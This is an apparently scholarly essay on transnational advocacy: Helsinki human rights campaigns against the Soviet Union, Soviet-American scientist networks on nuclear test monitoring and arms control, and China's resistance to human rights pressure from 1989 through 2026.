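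Wider releases followed in 1987. According to a 2020 tribute to Orlov by the Russian opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza, the head of the Soviet delegation in Vienna explained that holding these prisoners "created tensions in our relations with other countries". Officials of great powers rarely say openly that foreign criticism contributed to a decision. But this official was speaking to foreigners he wanted to please, so his remark is weaker evidence than a private record would be.

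The Vienna meeting ended in January 1989 with much more exact commitments than those of 1975. Governments promised to decide within three months on most applications to reunite families, and within three working days on urgent requests to travel. Any signatory could now demand information about a human rights case in another country, ask for a meeting about it and raise it with all the others. Individuals still had no right to file complaints. Moscow also got the human rights conference it wanted to host in 1991. The United States and Britain had withheld their agreement to the conference while they pressed for more releases and freer emigration.

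The campaign went through Keck and Sikkink's five stages out of order. The Soviet Union made its commitment before the network existed. The activists got their complaints onto the official agenda at Belgrade, but Soviet conduct then grew worse for six years, and anyone judging the campaign in 1983 would reasonably have called it a failure. Soviet conduct improved from 1986, and new procedures followed at Vienna.

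### The dispute over cause

In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the human rights norms in the Final Act undermined Communist rule. Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) gives more of the credit to the activists who used those norms. In her account, they made human rights a central subject of East-West diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. This contributed to organised dissent in Eastern Europe, freedom of movement for East Germans and better Soviet conduct, all of which helped end the Cold War.

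The historian Michael Cotey Morgan puts more weight on the diplomats. He argues that the West prevailed on every significant point in the negotiations, and rejects the usual story that it accepted Europe's postwar borders in exchange for human rights commitments. For example, the text allows states to change borders by agreement, although Moscow had hoped to make them permanent. Preston, reviewing Morgan's book, thinks this goes too far, because the Soviets accepted the human rights clauses only because they believed nobody could enforce them. But he accepts Morgan's argument that Brezhnev's signature led fairly directly to Gorbachev's reforms. If Morgan is right, the activists depended on an agreement that governments had made for their own reasons, and a campaign elsewhere could not count on having one.

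The National Security Archive describes the outcome as an unintended consequence, in which the Helsinki groups prepared the ground for Gorbachev. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian there, has made a similar argument from the Soviet records. This reading explains why the leadership signed and why it was slow to react, but it explains less well why the same pressure led to imprisonment under one leader and releases under another.

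Other explanations start with Soviet weakness. By the mid-1980s the war in Afghanistan had reached a stalemate and the price of oil, a vital Soviet export, had collapsed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms, and some of his advisers had long discussed arms control with foreign scientists. Oliver Bange, another historian whose work Pap summarises, argues that Gorbachev made concessions on human rights to get what he wanted in talks on military security. The East German secret police saw this as a sell-out.

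Orlov himself gave a mixed answer when Spencer (1992) interviewed him in *Orlov, Yury*. He mentioned rationed meat, Afghanistan and resistance in Poland, but he also thought that dissidents had influenced a younger generation of officials through underground writing. Ruslan Khasbulatov, later the speaker of the Russian parliament, told him that he had come across young people discussing Orlov's trial in the street and stayed all evening to talk. Orlov had an interest in believing that his sacrifice had mattered, but if he was right, some of the movement's influence came from ideas spreading inside the country rather than from foreign leverage.

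The timing strongly suggests that the network's pressure was not enough on its own. Repression peaked in the early 1980s, even as activists and Western governments pressed hard, and eased only under Gorbachev, who needed better relations with the West. But that need doesn't explain why his concessions included freeing prisoners and granting exit visas. Western governments had specifically asked for these, often using lists and reports that activists had compiled. Gorbachev's initial refusal to free more than one person on the list of 25 also suggests that he wasn't simply doing what he had wanted to do anyway. Most plausibly, economic trouble and Gorbachev determined when Moscow made concessions, while the network helped determine what they were. The larger claim that the network brought down the Soviet Union has much weaker support.

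Most verdicts on the Final Act around its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were favourable. The think tank CEPA noted that Cold War hawks held the accords in contempt in 1975 but that judgments are now kinder. The U.S. Helsinki Commission praised the accords as a foundation for people's democratic aspirations in *Bipartisan Helsinki Commission Leadership Mark 50th Anniversary of Helsinki Final Act* (2025), though the commission exists because of the accords and so is not a neutral judge. Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland, was more careful in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* (2023), writing that the Final Act did not cause the end of communist rule but may have hastened it.

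The anniversary writers were less sure that the gains would last. The Centre for European Reform asked in a subtitle whether the Final Act was now a relic. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, breaking the Act's principle on frontiers, and in January 2023 a Moscow court had ordered the Moscow Helsinki Group, which activists had revived in 1989, to dissolve.

### What made the case unusual

Activists partly succeeded against the Soviet Union, while similar pressure on China has achieved much less. The activists had several advantages in the Soviet case that help explain the difference and are hard to reproduce.

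- The activists' main ally was a rival superpower. Criticising Moscow was popular with American voters, and the Soviet Union had little economic power to punish the United States for it. The free-rider problem was therefore milder than usual, though the West European governments still held back at Belgrade.
- Moscow wanted things that its critics could supply, including credit, technology and limits on nuclear weapons. American officials could raise prisoners and emigration in the same talks.
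- The Soviet government had signed and published the text. Dissidents could say that they were asking it only to keep its word, and in 1990 the Russian supreme court accepted much of this argument when it annulled Orlov's conviction.
- The review meetings kept coming. A campaign that got nothing at Belgrade could prepare for Madrid and then Vienna, and Soviet diplomats had to answer for the same prisoners each time.
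- Enough people were willing to go to prison. New members joined the Moscow group after the first arrests, and the arrests themselves drew attention abroad. Bernstein remarked in 1979 that nothing had done more to publicise Soviet abuses than the persecution of the people reporting them.

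## How foreign experts reached Soviet policy without independent organisations

While the Helsinki dissidents were in labour camps, American and West European arms-control experts were meeting senior Soviet scientists on friendly terms. The experts relied on persuasion rather than public pressure, and they had no independent Soviet group to work with. Their partners worked for the state, mostly at the Academy of Sciences, and a few could speak directly to Soviet leaders.

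In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined what these contacts achieved on the Soviet side from Khrushchev's time to the early 1990s. He included issues with no such network and cases where Soviet policy did not soften, so his research is less open to the complaint that scholars of advocacy study only successes. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995), an article from the same project, concludes that the network had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defence.

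### Why a centralised state can change course quickly

Thomas Risse, one of the scholars behind the spiral model, argued in 1994 that foreigners with an idea need a way into the political system and partners inside it who can assemble a winning coalition. How hard these are to get depends on what Risse calls domestic structure: a country's political institutions, their ties to society and the values that most people take for granted.

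In the Soviet Union, the top leaders decided whom to listen to. Foreigners had few ways to reach them and could spend years talking to people who had no influence. But if the leader adopted their idea, the foreigners did not need to win over voters or a parliament. In the United States, almost anyone can find a sympathetic member of Congress, but that member then needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

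Risse tested this on "common security", the idea that in a nuclear age neither side can be safe unless the other feels safe too. An international commission under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, published a report on it in 1982. The commission included Georgy Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute for the study of the United States. In February 1986 Gorbachev used very similar language in a speech to the Communist Party congress. In West Germany the idea took about ten years to win over the main parties, and in the United States it remained a minority view.

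West Germans also had more reason than Americans to fear a war on their own soil, so institutions may not explain the whole difference. Institutions also can't explain the timing, because the Soviet Union was just as centralised under Brezhnev, when Risse finds that the same kind of contacts had almost no effect on policy. He argues that a centralised state lets foreign ideas influence policy quickly only once a receptive leader is in charge.

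### The search for someone to monitor the test site

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to keep developing new weapons and refused. Its officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating by conducting small ones.

Disagreement over verification had already prevented a complete test ban once. According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), President Kennedy insisted in 1962 on at least five or six inspections a year inside the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. The 1963 treaty therefore left underground tests legal.

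Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a small disarmament group. In October 1985 he met Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov suggested inviting a credible third party to check that the Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons, and von Hippel began looking for one. When von Hippel visited his office the following April, Velikhov first asked whether he had any ideas.

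Three candidates for monitoring the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests were presented at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators, could not monitor the moratorium unless the United States joined it. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey dropped out because the US administration would not let his agency take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group whose physicist Thomas Cochran had been working separately on a similar plan. On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

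Unlike in the usual boomerang, the person seeking foreign help, Velikhov, was a Soviet official, and he wanted it partly to strengthen his side of an argument in Moscow. Drawing on Soviet party documents, Hoffman (2010) recounts in *The Glasnost tours* that by the spring of 1986 Gorbachev was under pressure to resume nuclear testing, while Velikhov wanted the moratorium to continue.

The American team started setting up the first station on 9 July, less than 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo had objected strongly and that Gorbachev had then suggested dropping the project. Velikhov said he replied that the Americans were already there.

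The story may exaggerate how far he had got ahead of his superiors. The party Central Committee's formal approval, *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), is also dated 9 July, but it accepts a memorandum that six officials had submitted on 25 June. They included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry. The armed forces also won a condition that the Americans would have to turn off their monitors if Soviet testing resumed.

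### What the instruments showed

American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviets could hide a test by setting off a bomb during an earthquake. Von Hippel answered this objection in a talk to Gorbachev in July 1986, using recordings that a Norwegian station had made on 14 September 1979. The recordings showed only an earthquake at the low frequencies seismologists normally used, but at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz the earthquake signal faded and a sharp spike appeared. The spike came from a Soviet test of about half a kiloton, a few per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

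The team in Kazakhstan therefore chose seismometers that could record high frequencies. They began with portable instruments on the surface and planned permanent ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that these would detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. It estimated that the first year would cost the NRDC $2.4 million.

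The first recordings showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. Because of the military's condition, the stations could confirm that the site was quiet but could not record a Soviet nuclear explosion from close by. Instead, the scientists set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried the signals. This was good evidence that monitors near a known test site would work, though it did not show whether a country could hide a small test somewhere else.

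The project also bore on an older dispute, in which the United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests set by a 1974 treaty. According to *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, the accusation turned out to be mistaken, and this finding and the successful demonstration restarted stalled negotiations.

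The political result was that Moscow, which had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, had let foreigners put instruments beside its main nuclear test site.

### What each government did next

The Soviet leadership treated the stations partly as publicity. Under the resolution of 9 July, the propaganda department was to promote them with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the sites. Gorbachev maintained the moratorium through 1986, but the United States kept testing, and in February 1987 he allowed Soviet tests to resume.

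The Reagan administration made it difficult for the Soviet scientists to visit Nevada. It would let them see the proposed station sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method Washington preferred. They did not visit Nevada until 1988.

Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the House. The House then voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. Markey's aide Christopher Paine, who had attended the Moscow workshop, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even supporters of a test ban had thought the measure had no chance of passing. But the Senate had not agreed to it, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it that autumn.

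The American half of the story fits Risse's argument closely. The scientists reached Congress within weeks, but their allies needed another six years to win a majority in both chambers. An October 1992 law phased out American testing. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the United States has not ratified it.

By 1992 the stations were only one of several causes. The Cold War was over, and Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests again in October 1991. Von Hippel (2026) notes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that mass protests had broken out in Kazakhstan two years earlier, after an underground test leaked radioactivity. The second moratorium therefore followed the kind of public pressure that the experts had worked without.

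### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Scientists from both blocs had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, where they could discuss weapons without formally representing their governments. Many then passed on what they had heard. Their best-known claim to influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited both superpowers' missile defences. Supporters of the treaty argued that each side would otherwise build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Jeremy Stone, later the head of the Federation of American Scientists, made several trips to Moscow in the late 1960s to promote such a treaty.

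*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) quotes a 1972 draft report from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash. The report credits Pugwash with proposals that governments later used in treaties, including the ABM Treaty. It was internal, which makes it more credible than a public speech. But its purpose was to tell the Academy's leadership what Pugwash had accomplished, and it also lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and three other agreements. Pugwash is unlikely to have been decisive in all six.

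Both governments had other reasons to limit missile defences. Evangelista points to the rough equality of their arsenals and, particularly for Moscow, the cost of the arms race. Pugwash may have helped the two sides see the case for a treaty the same way, but nobody has shown that they needed its help to agree.

### Whether the experts changed anything

Gorbachev announced his moratorium before anyone had offered to monitor it, so the NRDC cannot have caused it. He also seems to have disliked nuclear weapons from the start. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes a moral revulsion so strong that it may have discouraged Gorbachev from learning more about the Soviet arsenal than he had to. A minister recalled that at a meeting in 1987 Gorbachev took no interest in the technical details of missiles.

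This supports the view that the experts gave a leader reasons for what he already wanted. But a leader who wants fewer weapons and has no patience for details depends on others for workable proposals. Risse questions the common view that Soviet economic weakness forced Gorbachev to change policy. Gorbachev's two predecessors faced similar economic trouble, yet under them Moscow walked out of arms talks in 1983 and sped up the deployment of new missiles.

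The monitoring stations are better evidence of influence than the moratorium. Allowing them meant giving up secrecy, which the Soviet state valued highly, and the military opposed them. The concession also matched what Velikhov and the Americans had proposed. Many of the details come from participants, who have an interest in the project's reputation, but the party documents confirm the main steps.

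It is harder to say who changed Gorbachev's mind on missile defence. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences in space. Stone had argued in Moscow the year before that cuts should come first, because Americans would stop supporting the plan once disarmament was under way. In February 1987 Stone and von Hippel discussed the subject with the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, at Sakharov's Moscow flat. The KGB had bugged the flat, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages, mostly facts about the two sides' forces.

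Days later Sakharov publicly urged the leadership to stop making cuts conditional on limits to the American plan. That December Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles without getting those limits. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, believe that Sakharov's speech helped persuade the Politburo. But Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev had been giving Gorbachev the same advice in private, and Soviet scientists had reached similar conclusions in their own studies. Foreign experts probably strengthened the argument, but little evidence suggests that Gorbachev needed to hear it from them.

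### Dependence on a few insiders

Few scientists anywhere had as much personal access to a national leader as Velikhov. He went to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser soon afterwards. The Americans had been meeting Velikhov since 1983, but von Hippel (2013) writes that they did not know then that he belonged to Gorbachev's circle, so their choice of contact was partly lucky.

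Even Velikhov could not always get approval for foreign visits. On 7 February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon claimed that the Soviets had lasers able to attack satellites. The Central Committee refused within five days, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov kept trying, and in July 1989 he took an American group there. Von Hippel, who was in the group, called the laser installation "sort of a relic".

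By then the system that had made Velikhov useful was breaking up. Evangelista finds that after 1989 foreign activists and their Russian partners were freer to campaign but less able to get their policies carried out. This is some of the best evidence for the domestic-structures argument, because it compares the same country before and after its institutions changed. It isn't conclusive, since the Soviet state was also collapsing and its leaders had more urgent problems than arms control.

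Treaties preserved some of the gains after Gorbachev lost power, though not permanently. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after Russia tested a missile the treaty banned. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

Evangelista is cautious about trying the same approach in China. The Soviet economy was in relative decline, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to spend less on weapons, while China's economy has been gaining on America's. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders would follow their advice if the security establishment objected. Anyone who now talks to Chinese AI scientists in the hope of influencing Beijing faces the same uncertainty.

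## How China has resisted human rights pressure

For about five years after 1989, the United States had some of the leverage over China that it had used on Argentina and the Soviet Union. It could make Chinese goods much more expensive for Americans, and Beijing repeatedly released prisoners to prevent this. Then Washington dropped the threat. At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats learned to defeat critical resolutions before anyone debated them, and European governments agreed to raise human rights in private instead. Inside China, the authorities exiled or jailed many of the people who might have kept foreigners informed.

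The pressure began after the night of 3 June 1989, when the army fired on people as it forced its way into central Beijing to clear pro-democracy demonstrators from Tiananmen Square. It killed at least several hundred people. Until then, Western governments had mostly avoided pressing China on human rights. President Carter had used a waiver to exempt China, but not the Soviet Union, from the emigration conditions of the Jackson-Vanik amendment. After the massacre, Western governments suspended arms sales, aid and high-level visits. Roberts (2024) reports in *How the 1989 Tiananmen Massacre Shaped China’s Approach to International Human Rights* that China's credit rating, foreign investment and export orders declined for two years. In August 1989, a UN sub-commission voted 15 to 9 for a mildly worded resolution on China, the first formal UN resolution to criticise the human rights record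 of a permanent member of the Security Council.

At first the boomerang worked much as Keck and Sikkink describe it. Kent (2001), in *States Monitoring States*, finds that Chinese officials resisted direct criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch but responded far more when the same information reached them through a vote in Congress or a visiting official with a list of prisoners. US-based groups such as Human Rights in China kept in open contact with dissidents still in China. John Kamm, an American businessman in Hong Kong, travelled back and forth to negotiate releases.

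### Trade status as leverage, 1990 to 1994

The most powerful tool was most-favoured-nation status, which gave China the same low tariffs that the United States gives nearly all its trading partners. Under the Jackson-Vanik amendment, the president had to renew China's status by 3 June each year, and Congress could try to overturn the decision.

China released prisoners shortly before American decisions that affected it. In January 1990 it announced that it had freed 573 people, a week before the House was due to vote on a bill to protect Chinese students in the United States. On 10 May it reported 211 more releases, twelve days before President George H. W. Bush announced that he would renew China's trade status. A Chinese diplomat who defected gave American officials a secret document that described political prisoners as one of the few "cards" Beijing could play in Washington. A private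 record like this makes it credible that American pressure influenced the releases. But arrests continued, and in early 1991 courts sentenced five leading dissidents to between two and thirteen years.

Bill Clinton made the threat to China's most-favoured-nation trade status more explicit. His executive order of 28 May 1993 set seven human rights conditions for renewing it the following year. Two, on emigration and exports of prison-made goods, were mandatory. On the other five, which included the treatment of prisoners and the protection of Tibetan culture, China had to make "overall, significant progress". Beijing was also bidding to host the 2000 Olympics. In September 1993, China released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known political prisoner, just before the International Olympic Committee voted to give the Games to Sydney.

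Meanwhile, American companies were becoming more interested in the Chinese market. Boeing and other large exporters lobbied for renewal without conditions, and Clinton's economic advisers largely sided with them against the State Department. Kent adds that Beijing cultivated these companies and signed trade deals that would make it costly for Washington to carry out its threat. When Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Beijing in March 1994, his hosts treated him with open contempt. On 23 May he reported that China had largely met the two mandatory conditions but done less well on the other five. Three days later Clinton renewed China's status anyway and ended the link between trade and human rights. In August the House of Representatives voted 356 to 75 against revoking the status.

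The detentions and trial that followed Clinton's announcement are good evidence that the threat had been affecting Chinese conduct. Within hours, police detained two activists, and security agents were soon searching for about 120 members of a workers' rights league. On 14 July a court began trying fifteen dissidents. The authorities had scheduled the trial for September 1993, then postponed it until after the Olympic vote, and later from April 1994 until after the trade decision. American pressure had delayed the trial, but the authorities did not drop the charges.

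Kent argues that the conditions were badly designed because they rewarded the number of prisoners released rather than changes to the law or the courts. By 1994 most of the famous prisoners were free, so Beijing could show further compliance only by arresting someone again and letting him go. Police rearrested Wei that April.

### Defeats at the Commission on Human Rights

After giving up the trade threat, the Clinton administration promised to "insist" on a resolution at the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose 53 member governments met in Geneva every spring. Members of Congress were still repeating that promise in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 364* (1998). The Commission's resolutions carried no penalties, so they offered only moral leverage, but Beijing took them seriously enough to send more than forty diplomats to the 1990 session.

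China's main defence was the "no-action" motion, a procedural vote to drop a draft resolution before any debate. It let governments help Beijing without having to declare China's record acceptable. The motion succeeded every time but once.

| Year | Votes for no action | Against | Abstentions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 20 | 16 | 17 | No debate |
| 1995 | Tied | Tied | – | The motion failed, and the resolution then lost by one vote |
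| 1996 | 27 | 20 | 6 | No debate |
| 1997 | 27 | 17 | 9 | No debate |
| 1999 | 22 | 17 | 14 | No debate |
| 2000 | 22 | 18 | 12 | No debate |
| 2001 | 23 | 17 | 12 | No debate |
| 2004 | 28 | 16 | 9 | No debate |

Seventeen governments abstained rather than take sides in the vote recorded in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Situation of human rights in China* (1994). The resolution's sponsors won some of them over in 1995 by lobbying early. According to Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Diplomacy, Western Hypocrisy and the U.N. Human Rights Commission* (1997), Clinton's national security adviser raised the resolution in three African capitals in December 1994, and the head of the American delegation telephoned Latin American governments. Poland had abstained in 1994, reportedly because China had offered to support its bid for a Security Council seat. After a Warsaw newspaper exposed the trade,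 Poland voted against China in 1995. The Philippines did the same after a territorial dispute in the South China Sea. Russia helped defeat the no-action motion but then unexpectedly voted against the resolution itself, which failed as a result.

Beijing responded to this narrow escape with visits, loans and contracts. After the 1996 session, all fifteen African members of the Commission sent or received senior visitors from China. The sums could be small, as with the $3.6 million Uganda got for a national stadium while that session was still meeting. Uganda had joined the Commission in time to vote with China that year. Human Rights Watch concedes that nobody can tie each gift to a vote, and China was also competing with Taiwan for diplomatic recognition. It also found that American officials visiting African members often didn't mention the resolution, so China faced little competition for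 these votes.

A stadium was less likely to win over European governments, but they wanted Chinese contracts. In March 1996, while a $2.1 billion Airbus order was undecided, France tried to arrange a deal in which the sponsors would drop the resolution in return for a few concessions. The deal collapsed because Beijing would not say when it would ratify two human rights treaties. The following year, France, Germany, Italy and Spain refused to sponsor a resolution, which broke the European Union's common position. Denmark introduced one instead, but the Commission blocked it by 27 votes to 17, according to The Irish Times' *US attacks UN over vote on rights in China*.

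In 1997 China threatened to cancel all its business with Danish companies. According to Human Rights Watch (1999), it never did, but some governments still remembered the threat when the next resolution on China's human rights record came up two years later. No Western government had sponsored one in 1998. The threat gave Beijing counter-leverage, since it discouraged other critics without China giving up any trade.

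Kate Millar of Agence France-Presse reported that in 2000, when China again avoided a debate, the Commission censured weaker states including Afghanistan, Burundi, Cuba, Iraq and Sudan. Yet the sponsors of the resolution on China were close to winning. If four of that year's twelve abstainers had voted against China's motion to block debate, the vote would have been tied, and a tie had been enough to defeat a similar motion in 1995. Human Rights Watch (2000) criticised the White House, including Clinton, for doing too little to lobby for votes.

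The United States lost its seat on the UN Commission on Human Rights in May 2001 and did not sponsor a resolution on China in the next two years, according to the American government notice *U.N. Rights Commission Shelves Motion Criticizing China* (2004). It tried for the last time in 2004, and the Commission shelved the motion. Beijing counted this as China's eleventh victory since 1990, according to China Daily's *China foils US' human rights motion again* (2004).

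### From public votes to closed dialogues

Beijing offered regular private talks on human rights as an alternative to resolutions, and it timed these offers well. In January 1997, when the European Union's human rights working group was about to decide whether to sponsor a resolution, China suddenly proposed talks for 14 February. The EU had been trying to arrange such a meeting for months. Some European governments used the proposal as a reason to delay the decision, and diplomats told Human Rights Watch that China offered nothing at the meeting. Over the next few years, Britain, Australia, Canada and others started or resumed dialogues of their own.

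Kent describes these dialogues as monitoring on terms the target chose, without bargaining, sanctions or publicity. Activists could not hold China to unpublished promises, and could not easily tell whether their own governments had raised a case.

Private talks let a government give way without appearing to obey foreigners. In May 1994 an American envoy secretly obtained minor concessions in Beijing while China was refusing even token gestures in public. But Kent finds that China complied less during the quiet diplomacy after 1994 than during the public threats before it. Joanna Weschler of Human Rights Watch argued in 1999 that Beijing had agreed to dialogues because of public pressure. The German political scientist Katrin Kinzelbach later reconstructed fifteen years of the European Union's talks with China and concluded that they had been ineffective. The EU has continued the talks and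 held the fortieth round in 2025.

### Breaking the domestic link

The Chinese government learned early that letting a dissident leave could be as useful as jailing him. It at first refused to let the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi go abroad after he took refuge in the American embassy, but when he left in June 1990, his influence at home faded. Kent writes that the authorities then adopted exile as a policy, allowing Wei Jingsheng and others to leave but not to return. Each departure pleased foreign governments and removed someone who could organise people or collect evidence inside China.

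The authorities also stopped people from reaching UN bodies. In September 2013, police at Beijing's airport detained Cao Shunli, a lawyer on her way to Geneva for human rights training before a UN review of China. She died in custody six months later.

By 2015, a loose movement of "rights defence" lawyers had become the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Moscow Helsinki Group. They represented evicted residents, religious believers and jailed activists, and they could give foreigners reliable accounts of individual cases. From 9 July that year, police across the country questioned or detained about 300 lawyers, legal assistants and activists. Courts later convicted several of subversion or related crimes, and other lawyers lost their licences.

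China has also restricted foreign non-governmental organisations through a law, in force since 1 January 2017, that put them under the police rather than the civil affairs ministry. To open an office in mainland China, a foreign group must find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it, and to run a temporary project it needs a Chinese partner. Police may question staff and inspect accounts, and Chinese groups may not take money from foreign organisations that have not registered or filed their activities. A foreign charity working on health or education can often find a sponsor, but a group that investigates torture has almost no chance, because a state-approved body would have to be willing to answer for it.

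These controls make it much harder for a group like Orlov's to form, though they have not cut off all information. Researchers have used satellite images, government documents and accounts from people who left to learn a great deal about Xinjiang, the far western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. These sources can reveal that a prison exists, but they are much less useful for getting a foreign government's demands discussed inside China.

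### Xinjiang at the Human Rights Council

From 2017 Chinese authorities detained an estimated one million Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim people of about 11 million. The campaign over these detentions tested Weschler's 1999 suggestion that governments could get around China's counter-leverage by acting together, in numbers too large for Beijing to punish one by one. Kenneth Roth, who ran Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, describes the attempt in ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices*, an excerpt from his memoir. In July 2019 activists persuaded 25 governments to sign a joint statement at the Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission in 2006, but none of them dared to read it aloud. Britain read out another statement that October without suffering much for it, and by October 2022 the number of signatories had reached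 50.

The UN's human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, published a report on Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended. It found that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". Western governments then asked the Council to debate the report. Their draft request, which The Geneva Observer (2022) printed in full, was two clauses long and condemned nobody. Roth relays a report that China's leader, Xi Jinping, personally telephoned several heads of state about the vote.

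On 6 October the Council rejected the debate by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. This was only the second time in the Council's sixteen years that a motion had failed, according to The New Arab's *UN body rejects historic debate on China's human rights record in Xinjiang* (2022). The 17 supporters listed by Human Rights Voices included Somalia, Honduras and Paraguay, so support extended beyond the West. But Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar voted with China, and GMA Network's *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate* (2022) names Brazil, India, Mexico and Ukraine among those that abstained. Governments had become more willing to criticise China when they could do so together, but the proposal still needed three more votes from the abstainers to pass.

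The Council has still not held that debate. In August 2026, four years after Bachelet's report, the activist network Chinese Human Rights Defenders complained that Chinese officials had faced "no serious scrutiny" at the UN (*China*, 2026). The United States, China's most powerful critic, withdrew from the Council in February 2025. China is leaving too when its term ends in December 2026. The rules bar members from serving a third consecutive term, so China is not among the fifteen states just elected (Xinhua, *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council*, 2026). On 5 December 2026 the United States and several other countries issued another joint statement on China's record. China responded with its own, which it said 88 other states had joined (Xinhua, *China refutes U.S. accusations on human rights*, 2026).

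Material leverage has also returned in a narrower form. In December 2021 Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bars imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that they were not made with forced labour. Xinjiang produces about a fifth of the world's cotton and, by Roth's figures, 45 per cent of the polysilicon used in solar panels. Its exports to the United States fell sharply, but its exports to the European Union rose by a third in 2022. A ban by one large buyer costs the target less when another large buyer stays in the market. China has also tried to make such measures look illegitimate. People's Daily's *China condemns tariff abuses under pretext of "forced labour"* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China spoke in Geneva on behalf of nearly 20 countries against tariffs imposed "under the pretext of 'forced labour'".

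### Stalled progress or a stable policy

Scholars disagree about whether China has been moving slowly through the phases of the spiral model or has found a way to avoid them. Some placed it in the third phase, tactical concessions, by 2003. This reading fits events after 1989 well. Beijing first rejected foreign criticism as interference, then released prisoners, and in 1991 published an official paper that accepted the language of human rights but ranked subsistence above all other rights.

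In the model, tactical concessions such as freeing prisoners and signing treaties encourage a government's critics at home, who then demand that it keep its word. Wachman (2001), in *Does the diplomacy of shame promote human rights in China?*, argues that this process stalled because China had no viable opposition to take up the demand and because foreign governments relaxed the pressure whenever trade was at stake. He also doubts that China's leaders felt shame. Many had suffered under Mao Zedong, when abuses were far worse and foreigners said little, and they probably found it insulting that criticism grew after life had improved.

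Kinzelbach calls China "a particularly hard case" in her chapter for the 2013 volume on the spiral model, according to a summary by GPPi, the Berlin institute where she worked. The government suppresses activists at home and has enough international power to weaken the tools that outsiders use. She still finds some of the progress towards compliance that the model predicts.

Stephen Noakes offers a different explanation in *The Advocacy Trap*, which compares several transnational campaigns aimed at China. He finds that success depended less on how hard activists pushed than on how well their cause fitted the state's own aims. Kent's evidence from the 1990s is consistent with this. China made concessions on individual prisoners and on studying foreign law, but not on talks with the Dalai Lama, religious persecution or anything else that seemed to threaten the Communist Party's control.

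Events since 2003 favour Noakes. If China's promises had constrained its government, it should have found it harder to arrest lawyers in 2015 and detain Uyghurs in 2017. Defenders of the spiral model can reply that it always allowed for governments stalling or slipping back, but a theory that allows for every outcome gives advocates little guidance. The original model also barely covers governments that change the bodies meant to judge them, as China did by winning votes in Geneva.

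### Which concessions changed behaviour

Prisoner releases are the clearest effect of foreign pressure. Their timing, the defector's document and the crackdown after May 1994 suggest that American leverage caused many of them. The releases mattered a great deal to the people freed, but the government could still rearrest them and often did.

China gained credit for signing two human rights treaties without accepting all their obligations. It signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1997 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, while Western governments were deciding whether to sponsor resolutions. It ratified the first in February 2001, with a reservation on workers' rights (Human Rights Watch 2001), but has never ratified the second, which covers fair trials and free speech.

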